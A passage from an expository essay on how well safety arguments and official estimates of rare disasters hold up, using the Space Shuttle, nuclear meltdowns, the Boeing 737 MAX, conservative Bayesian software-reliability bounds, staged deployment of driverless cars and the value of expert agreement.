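0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

or one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure. They infer that even serious doubt about their method should change its answers by no more than a factor of ten. This covers doubt about whether to use the formula, but not doubt about the numbers that go into it. If P(X|not A) is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the corrected risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion, which is only twice the report's figure.

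### A second argument

Some doubt about a safety argument always remains, but a second argument can reduce it. Suppose an argument has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 if every argument fails. With only one argument, the risk from argument failure is one in 100,000. A second argument that is equally reliable and fully independent would reduce it to one in 10 million, because both would fail only once in 10,000 cases.

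Now suppose that both arguments rely on the same measurement, which has a one in 500 chance of being badly wrong. Each argument still has a 1% chance of failing overall.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.20% |

When the arguments share a measurement, the second reduces the risk only to about one in 500,000, and the third hardly reduces it further. Checking the measurement would be a better use of time than adding more arguments.

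The successive arguments about black holes at the LHC are an attempt at this kind of protection, but they share some assumptions, including estimates of cosmic rays. Shared habits of thought are harder to spot than shared data. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units blew apart during a test. According to Johnson, the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, was "dumbfounded" that the designers had missed a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. If each review had an independent one in ten chance of missing the error, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. More likely, the reviewers made the same assumptions as the designers.

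Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that analysts try to reach the same result from different theories, and that a red team argue for danger while a blue team tries to assess the risk objectively. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems optimistic for particle physics, where it is hard to find a red team with no stake in the result. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research.

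## How have official estimates of rare disasters held up?

We can check official estimates of disaster risk by counting the flights or years and comparing the forecast with what happened. This is a more direct guide to how often safety arguments fail than error rates from journals and hospitals.

If an estimate gives a probability p per use, then n uses should produce an average of λ = n × p disasters. When p is small and the uses are independent, the chance of exactly k disasters is

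e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Adding up this chance for the observed number and every larger number gives the probability of a record at least this bad if the estimate is correct. If that probability is one in a million, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, but if it is 20%, the record may just be bad luck.

### The Space Shuttle

Seven astronauts died when the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

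The Shuttle flew 135 times. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke up on its return from the 113th, in 2003.

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0135 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that NASA's director of Shuttle operations later gave the middle figure as the agency's pre-Challenger estimate. The Shuttle's record contradicts both official figures and fits the engineers' estimate.

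NASA had better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care could bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

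Officials also treated past success as proof of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion suggested that nobody understood what was happening.

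The engineers sometimes disagreed. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per flight, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle, but that doesn't settle who was right, because even at 1 in 100 they had a 26% chance of getting through all 135 flights.

Near the end of the programme, NASA used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of the early Shuttle flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites the newspaper *Florida Today* for the results. The chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. If these figures are right, the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, which it did. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*,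 adds that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after accidents, and sometimes rose. In the late 1990s, a change in how NASA applied insulating foam to the fuel tank increased it by about 80%.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates how much of this risk could have been known in 1986. It removes from NASA's modern model what engineers learned from the two accidents. The reduced model puts the risk just before Challenger's last flight at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the full risk. A careful analysis at the time would therefore have understated the risk by a factor of about five, while management's figure understated it by a factor of about 10,000.

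Later official estimates were much closer. A limited analysis in 1998 put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 234 per flight. The recalculation suggests this was too low, since it put the true risk in late 1997 at about three times what a detailed analysis would have found then. The flight record alone doesn't rule the estimate out. Columbia was the only loss in the 47 flights from the start of 1998, and a risk of 1 in 234 would have given an 18% chance of at least one loss.

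### How analysts calculate the risk of a meltdown

By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a risk as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) therefore used probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts and the error rates of operators.

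Analysts begin with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and draw an event tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. To find how often a system fails, they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to combinations of failed parts. They multiply the parts' failure probabilities if all the parts must fail, and add them if any one failure is enough.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in ten years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power with a probability of

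0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 years. The analyst repeats this for thousands of possible accidents and adds up the results.

But if a flood cuts the outside supply and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose all power about a hundred times as often as the calculation implies. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, applies the same reasoning to the Japanese plant at Fukushima, where the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of 13 backup generators at once. Even if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independent failures would disable exactly 12 in the same year only once in about 100 billion years.

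The *Reactor Safety Study* put the risk of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study team acknowledged that nobody could prove the analysis complete, but thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

The study is often remembered as an example of false confidence, and its summary deserves that reputation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, the summary presented low probabilities so confidently that it hid how uncertain they were, and the commission partly rejected the study in 1979. But *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) shows that the calculation also corrected officials' earlier, more optimistic assumption that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The draft study put the probability at 1 in 17,000 and traced much of the risk to small leaks, human error and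 failures with a common cause. Weaknesses of this kind led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

Some estimates from the same period held up far worse. General Electric claimed that a reactor had less than a 1 in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when a routine disturbance required it. An adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission called this "nonsense", and other experts estimated the chance at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

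### The record of meltdowns

Any test of the 1 in 20,000 figure depends on which reactors and accidents are counted. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years of power generation worldwide up to the end of 2011: one in Scotland in 1967 and those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues leave out the Scottish accident. Raju includes smaller accidents, such as the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at a French reactor in 1969.

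| Record | Core melts | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to 2011 | 1 | 0.19 | 17% |
| World, Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 0.75 | 4% |
| World, Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 0.74 | 0.7% |
| World, Raju, to 2012 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.014% |

All of these counts treat the three reactors that melted at Fukushima as one accident. Raju prefers to count them separately, for a total of eight accidents, but the formula assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

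The *Reactor Safety Study* covered only American water-cooled reactors, whose record of one accident in 3,731 reactor-years could easily be bad luck. But the worldwide record contradicts 1 in 20,000 as a figure for reactors in general, though not by a huge margin. Rose and Sweeting's best estimate is one core melt in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The *Reactor Safety Study* allowed for an error of about a factor of five in its probabilities, which would extend its range to 1 in 4,000.

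The world's reactors ran for at least another 5,000 reactor-years between 2012 and 2024 without a core melt. If the rate were still 1 in 3,700 reactor-years, the chance of this would have been about one in four. Including those years raises the 0.7% in the table to about 2%.

Later studies of particular American and German reactors gave average figures from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, so the more pessimistic ones agree well with the record. Regulators also use targets, which people can mistake for measurements. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on the safety of space settlements, points out that the American guideline of about 1 in 10,000 for core damage is not an observed frequency. Four core melts are about two and a half times as many as that rate would produce on average.

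The makers of newer reactors claim far lower risks. Areva gave 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for its EPR design, and Westinghouse gave 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Given the accidents so far, Raju calculates a probability of about 3 in 10^18 that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure. Allowing for steady improvement in safety raises that probability only to about 1 in 10^11.

These tiny numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the accidents happened in older reactors of other designs. Raju's model with improvement also caps the improvement in safety standards since the first commercial reactors at a factor of 50. To meet Areva's claim, the EPR would have to be about 550 times safer than the average reactor in Raju's record, so the cap practically rules out the claim in advance. Still, operating experience gives no support to a figure like 1 in 1.4 million, so the case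 for it has to rest on the calculation and account for the chance that the calculation is wrong.

### Objections to pooling

Some nuclear experts reject pooling reactors to estimate an accident rate, for reasons described in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015). They say there is no fixed rate to measure, because every reactor is different and the industry changes its plants after each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators trained on full simulators of their own control rooms. Specialists in risk assessment add that many of their studies deliberately leave out external events such as earthquakes, so critics should not read the results as the total risk.

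Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty with firms that learn from their losses, but still find stable patterns. They collected data on 174 accidents since 1946, including many that were expensive but released little radiation, and tested whether the pattern had changed. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent until around the time of Chernobyl, after which the rate settled at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year.

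The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the distribution of costs developed a much fatter tail, and Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents. The industry seems to have learned to prevent ordinary accidents better than extreme ones, though the evidence about extreme accidents comes from very few events.

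From these patterns, Wheatley and colleagues forecast a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and the same chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. Such forecasts are hard to refute, because even if the first is correct, there is a 50% chance that ten years will pass without such an accident.

Accident records are incomplete. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical list of accidents, so they relied on a newspaper and an academic researcher. In their data, the United States has about 13 known accidents and incidents per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with fewer than four elsewhere. Either American reactors have more accidents and incidents, or other countries report fewer of theirs.

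The objections to pooling reactor records are strongest against using the world average to predict the risk of one modern reactor, and they do much less to defend the official figures. A study that leaves out earthquakes may be correct about everything it covers, but people living near the plant need to know the total risk. If reactors differ too much for their records to be combined, no single design has enough operating experience to confirm a claim of one in a million.

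### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is stricter than the nuclear guidelines. It applies separately to each failure that regulators class as catastrophic, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board.

When American and European regulators set the limit on catastrophic failures in airliners, these aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one per billion hours. The rule allows less severe failures more often, once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure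 and once in 100,000 for a "major" one.

Testing cannot confirm the rate of rare disasters, so manufacturers calculate it. The result depends on how they classify each failure, as in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, using data from a single sensor. Boeing classified a false activation in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. America's National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. A congressional investigation reported that Boeing had assumed a reaction time of four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

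On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that MCAS controlled. In December it estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet expected to grow to nearly 5,000 aircraft. It allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

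By then the MAX had made about half a million flights, totaling somewhat more than a million hours. If false activation had met the limit for a catastrophic failure, the chance of two crashes in that time would have been about one in a million. But Boeing only had to meet a limit of one false activation per 100,000 hours, which allowed more than ten in that time. Investigators know of three, on the two flights that crashed and on a flight the day before the Lion Air crash, when the crew regained control. The fault was therefore no more common than the rules allowed, but Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would nearly always survive it.

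The FAA's forecast also looks too low, though the evidence is weaker. It predicted fifteen crashes over nearly 5,000 aircraft and at least 30 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance of a crash among the few hundred MAXs flying between December and March. The crash that followed could have been bad luck, but more likely the FAA, too, expected too much of the pilots.

### Why flying is still so safe

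Airliners in general have an excellent record. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Those flights add up to perhaps 100 million hours, in which the regulators' budget would allow about ten fatal accidents from system failures alone. The seven accidents had various causes, so the number due to system failures was probably well below ten. The statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in the decade from 1968 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

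The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that this record does not vindicate the calculations, even though it appears to. Downer agrees that airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but doubts that tests and calculations could have established this in advance. He attributes this reliability to decades of service, in which investigators examined each accident and manufacturers corrected its causes. Because manufacturers change their designs only slightly from one generation to the next, most of what they have learned still applies to new aircraft. Regulators can then predict that a new airliner will be safe mainly because it closely resembles earlier ones.

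Rockets provide some independent support. Benjamin and colleagues compared early failure rates with the risks that engineers could have identified at the time. The total risk at first was about ten times the identifiable risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. The Delta was based on the earlier Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its first ten launches. Engineers replaced the unreliable parts, and the Delta started with hardly any risk beyond what they could identify. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) likewise finds that new rockets fail much more often in early flights than risk assessments predict, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle.

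Concorde also fits the pattern, though a single crash is weak evidence. It was unlike any other airliner in service in the West, and its small fleet had one fatal crash in about 90,000 flights, a rate dozens of times higher than that of ordinary jets.

The MAX is a harder case for Downer's explanation, since it was a modified version of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s. Boeing relied on pilots' long experience with older 737s, but those pilots had never dealt with MCAS. A long service record helps only if someone can tell which changes are small enough for the record to still apply, and that judgement can be wrong. Calculating a risk can also be useful even when the final number is wrong. The *Reactor Safety Study* probably understated the risk of a meltdown, yet it drew attention to the kinds of fault that caused the next meltdown.

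### Disasters attract study

The Shuttle, Fukushima and the MAX are famous because they failed, so their official risk estimates are a biased sample. Suppose 100 industries each correctly estimate a 5% chance of a disaster over the next 30 years. About five will have one. Investigators will study those five closely, and those industries' estimates will look wrong even though all 100 were correct.

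Selection of this kind could easily explain a result with a 17% chance, like the American reactor record, and perhaps one with a 1% chance, like the second MAX crash. It cannot reconcile the Shuttle's record with the estimate from NASA's management. Even if the Shuttle were the worst of 1,000 programmes whose equally confident estimates were all correct, the chance that any of them would do so badly would be only about one in 1,000.

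Wrong estimates can also go unnoticed. If a plant's owners claim that the risk of a disaster is one in a million per year and the true risk is one in 10,000, the plant still has a 99.6% chance of running for 40 years without one. Nobody will then have much reason to recheck the estimate, so we cannot infer from the famous failures what share of such estimates is wrong.

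## Can cautious operation earn confidence that testing cannot?

Engineers usually know something about a system before it runs, such as how simple the design is and what reviewers have checked. Combining this knowledge with a clean record from limited use can support a much lower risk figure than the record alone.

### From a design to a credence

British regulators tried this in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software in the main protection system had to act in an emergency, and it was originally required to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough,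 partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted one in 1,000 based on the development work and analysis of the code. Extensive testing later supported that figure.

Some of those involved seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident the software's chance of failure was no worse than one in 10,000, they could cautiously treat one in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues calculated that, before the software has any operating record, this requires the assessor to be 99.91% sure of the one in 10,000 figure. Even a 0.1% chance that the software always fails would by itself bring the overall chance of failure to one in 1,000.

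Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggests that work such as code review gives confidence that software contains no faults, and software without faults never fails. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for such work on the most critical software. Rushby treats the resulting confidence as a probability, which failure-free flight tests can then raise, and proposes experiments to check the theory. Until someone has done those experiments, choosing a probability for software that meets the 71 objectives is a matter of judgement.

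A standard Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to give a weight to every possible failure rate. Experts find it hard to state even one or two points on the resulting curve, so analysts often choose a convenient shape. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the shape can matter. An assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free uses to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be failure-free. Suppose the assessor instead keeps only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Taking the worst case for everything else, the assessor then needs 46,861 failure-free uses.

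The second assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can justify, then finds which of the priors consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer.

### From one in five to one in 10,000

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a new system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and will say nothing more. The worst prior that fits this statement puts 80% on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000, the highest the claim allows, and 20% on some higher rate z. Before the first use, the worst z is 1, or certain failure, so the bound on the risk is about one in five.

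A single clean use rules out certain failure. After n clean uses, the harm that a rate z can still do is proportional to

z × (1 − z)^n

A very high failure rate would almost certainly have caused a failure by now, and a very low one adds little risk. The product of the failure rate z and the probability of n uses without failure is largest when z is about 1/n, so after 1,000 clean uses the worst alternative is a rate of about one in 1,000.

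| | Rate of one in 100,000 | Rate of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before any use | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of 1,000 clean uses | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| Weight × chance | 0.792 | 0.0735 |
| Weight × chance × rate | 0.0000079 | 0.0000735 |

Dividing the total of the last row by the total of the row above gives the bound on the chance that the next use fails:

(0.0000079 + 0.0000735) / (0.792 + 0.0735) ≈ 0.000094

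or slightly less than one in 10,000. An assessor who began by treating every rate as equally likely would need about 10,000 clean uses to get this far. The saving depends heavily on the initial credence.

| Credence in one in 100,000 | Bound before the first use | Clean uses needed for a bound of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | One in 2 | About 3,100 |
| 80% | One in 5 | About 940 |
| 95% | One in 20 | About 210 |
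| 99% | One in 100 | About 40 |

An assessor who claims 99% confidence when the evidence justifies only 80% will therefore stop more than twenty times too early. As a remedy, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) recommends studying how often past claims about similar systems turned out to be wrong.

For the assessor who starts at 80%, the bound after a hundred or more clean uses is close to 0.00001 + 0.085/n. A stronger main claim would shrink the first term, but that term matters only after thousands of uses. A fallback claim helps much more early on, as Strigini (2025) explains in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. Before the first use, a fallback of one in 1,000 cuts the bound from one in five to one in 4,800, but after 1,000 clean uses it barely lowers the bound, because higher rates are already implausible given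 that record.

The bound never falls below one in 100,000, even after a billion uses without a failure, because the assessor gave no weight to lower rates. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this limit by also assigning some probability to the system having no faults. They think experts could more easily defend a belief that simple, formally verified software has no faults than a belief that a complicated system has some tiny failure rate.

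Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst case also depends on the question. Suppose the assessor wants to know the probability that the true rate is below one in 10,000. The two rates in the calculation above give about 92% after 1,000 clean uses. But the worst alternative for this question is a rate just above one in 10,000, at which a system would complete 1,000 uses without failure about 90% of the time. With that alternative, the assessor can be only 81% sure, barely more than at the start. The assessor can therefore learn a lot about the next use from 1,000 clean uses, but very little about the next million.

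### Bootstrapping

A company can apply this reasoning by starting small and using each accident-free stage to justify a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this bootstrapping and calculate how fast the stages can grow. In the simplest version, the assessor states only a credence that the system has no dangerous design fault. The assessor can then be 95% sure that a further amount of operation, equal to a multiple of the accident-free operation so far, will also be free of accidents.

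| Credence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation covered, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

One of the paper's examples is a driverless car for public roads. The assessor is 80% sure that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance that each stage will be free of accidents. These figures allow each stage to include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. The company could run one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. If there are no accidents, those 13 car-months support another 39, which is a little over four months for the nine cars.

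Rapid growth uses up this allowance quickly. In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years in a restricted setting such as a mine. At a multiple of five, the clean record covers the same five vehicles for ten more years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will do that much driving in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period covered never falls below about 15 months.

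The argument holds only until the first accident. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable early in testing, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million. But a car with exactly that accident rate still has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres. The method therefore suits the early testing of such a car, and possibly the whole working life of a truck in a mine.

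Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, objects in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that bootstrapping from test mileage exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer argues that the system is probably perfect. The numbers above support his objection. During the first month the car has no clean record, so the only assurance of safety is the 80% credence. In the worst case the chance of an accident is 20%, twice what the assessor accepts in later stages, and other road users have no say in whether to take that risk.

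Koopman suggests bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. Engineers can often strengthen a safety case on a test track or in simulation, without endangering the public. But the safety case can also be wrong, so some risk will remain when the first car reaches the road. Bishop and colleagues also require reasonable confidence before the first stage. They and Koopman disagree mainly over how much a few months without incident should count towards the next expansion.

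### Changes between stages

The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but developers of driverless cars constantly update their software. Bishop and colleagues would still count the record from before an update if the developer can show convincingly that the update has not made the car less safe. This is difficult for machine-learning software, where repairs may raise and lower the failure rate without any lasting improvement. Koopman thinks that releasing updates in phases has the same flaw as bootstrapping, because the first people to encounter each new version again bear the risk.

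After a system fails and is repaired, an assessor can keep the old record, count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that this is more cautious than discarding the record and starting again. With the record kept, the assessor who needed 4,602 failure-free uses would need 9,229 uses in total, including the failure. With the three-fact prior, the total rises from 46,861 to 52,320.

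Unchanged software can become dangerous in a new setting. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, went into use in 1982 and gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of its code came from an older machine whose hardware could block an overdose when the software failed. The Therac-25 lacked that hardware, and its software skipped safety checks when a number occasionally overflowed to zero. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), confidence from earlier use had led to less testing, although the change of setting would have invalidated any argument from that experience. If engineers know how the mix of situations will change, they can sometimes recalculate the bound on the probability of failure, using a method Bishop and Povyakalo give in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.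 In the case of the Therac-25, nobody knew at the time that the missing hardware was the change that mattered.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

Test results may also depend on one another. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows some chance that successes cluster. This could happen if the tests are all too easy, or if the equipment that checks the answers misses failures. In the extreme case, a system that passes the first test passes all the others too, so 100,000 passed tests provide no more evidence than one.

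One of their examples uses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor is 63% sure before testing that the system meets this target, and allows a 5% chance that successes cluster. Their formula gives these results.

| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Lowest justified confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
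| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 17% |

The last column falls because a long run without failures has two possible explanations. If the tests are independent, the failure rate must be extremely low, and the assessor initially gave little weight to rates that low. If the tests cannot reveal failures, a clean run is expected, however long it is. After enough successes, the second explanation becomes more likely, and in the worst case a system whose tests cannot reveal failures misses the target.

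The last column shows the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Its decline does not mean that testing makes a system worse, or that every reasonable person's confidence would fall. An assessor who also thought the software might have no faults would see a much smaller decline, since faultless software would also pass every test. But the result gives testers a good reason to stop adding tests and check whether the existing ones work, for instance by planting a known fault to see if the tests catch it.

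In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that a clean record can give less confidence than one with a few failures. A failure among many successes shows that the tests can detect failures, which a clean record does not. They also found that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, because favourable results will eventually lower it.

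Incomplete records cause a different problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should carry out its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and some logs record only that it failed. When there were no failures, the missing detail made no difference. They then calculated how many more correct decisions would restore 95% confidence if the monitor failed once after about 900 billion correct ones. An assessor whose log omitted the type of failure needed roughly 10 billion, while one who knew the type needed about 10 trillion.

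The more detailed log leads to the more cautious answer because good software might almost never make a particular kind of mistake, so a single example of it would be strong evidence that the software is bad. If the assessor assumes less about how rare each kind of failure could be, no number of later successes would restore confidence. An assessor who assumes the worst case consistent with a vague log can therefore still be far too optimistic.

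### Failures that people can learn from

Staged use limits harm by letting people stop after the first failure, but it does not make that failure less likely. If each use has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 uses have a 63% chance of causing at least one, whether they take place in five stages or on a single day. If the disaster is terminal, staging does not limit the harm either, because nobody survives to cancel the next stage.

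Early stages can still give warning of a terminal outcome if smaller failures of the same kind come first and people survive and recognise them. Strigini therefore looks for "surprise-free" operation under strict monitoring, which is a higher standard than operation without accidents. Seal erosion on Space Shuttle flights was such a surprise, but officials counted those flights as successes.

The seizure implant shows staged release at its best. Suppose its fault kills one wearer in 1,000 each year. The company gives the implant to 100 people for a year, then to 1,000 others and then to 10,000, and stops after any stage in which a wearer dies from the fault. On average, the fault will kill about four people. If a million people had received the implant at once, about 1,000 would have died from the fault in the first year. But the benefit depends on doctors recognising the cause. Epilepsy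 can itself kill, and if doctors blamed it for these deaths, all three stages would appear free of deaths from the fault.

Now suppose instead that all the implants take commands from one server, and that the engineers see a 20% chance of a fault that would send every wearer a fatal pulse once 500,000 devices are connected. All three stages will pass without a death whether or not the fault exists. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it exists after those stages is

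(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

which is where it started. An assessor who put the 11,100 clean wearer-years into the earlier formula would report a bound of about one in 57,000 for the next one, because the formula assumes that every use carries the same risk. To learn anything about this fault, the engineers would have to connect 500,000 simulated devices to the server before any wearers depended on it.

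## Does agreement among experts show that a technology is safe?

When testing cannot reveal a fault, as with the implants that share a server, people usually turn to experts. Their agreement is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on what they agree about and how likely they would be to agree if they were wrong.

### What experts can agree on

Neurologists and engineers who agree that the seizure implant is safe may mean that a circuit prevents a fatal pulse, or only that nobody has seen a death from the fault. They may also mean that the yearly risk is below some figure, such as one in 100,000, or that the risk is worth taking.

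Experts know more than other people about the device's circuit and the medical records. They have less authority on the probability of harm unless someone has checked their forecasts of similar events. Nobody can do that for AI researchers who estimate the chance of human extinction in surveys. A neurologist can explain what is at stake, but has no special authority on how much danger a wearer should accept in return for fewer seizures.

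Experts may also judge their own activities more leniently than other people's. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that American regulators often act when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet the Department of Energy started the Brookhaven collider even though one model showed only that the risk to the whole Earth was below one in 10,000. American law largely leaves agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. Johnson would let courts review such decisions, because judges have no stake in the research. Judges would still need physicists to explain the danger, but they could consider how much of it the public should bear without being trained in physics.

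### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of hiding a fatal flaw. If it is sound, experts will agree that it is safe 99% of the time. If it is flawed, they will still agree 5% of the time, because they share a blind spot. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a flaw after they agree is

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. Agreement has cut the risk about twentyfold, which is valuable, but the result is still 500,000 times higher than one in a billion. To get that low, the experts would have to agree wrongly in only about one flawed case in 10 million. No profession has a long enough record to show that it is so reliable.

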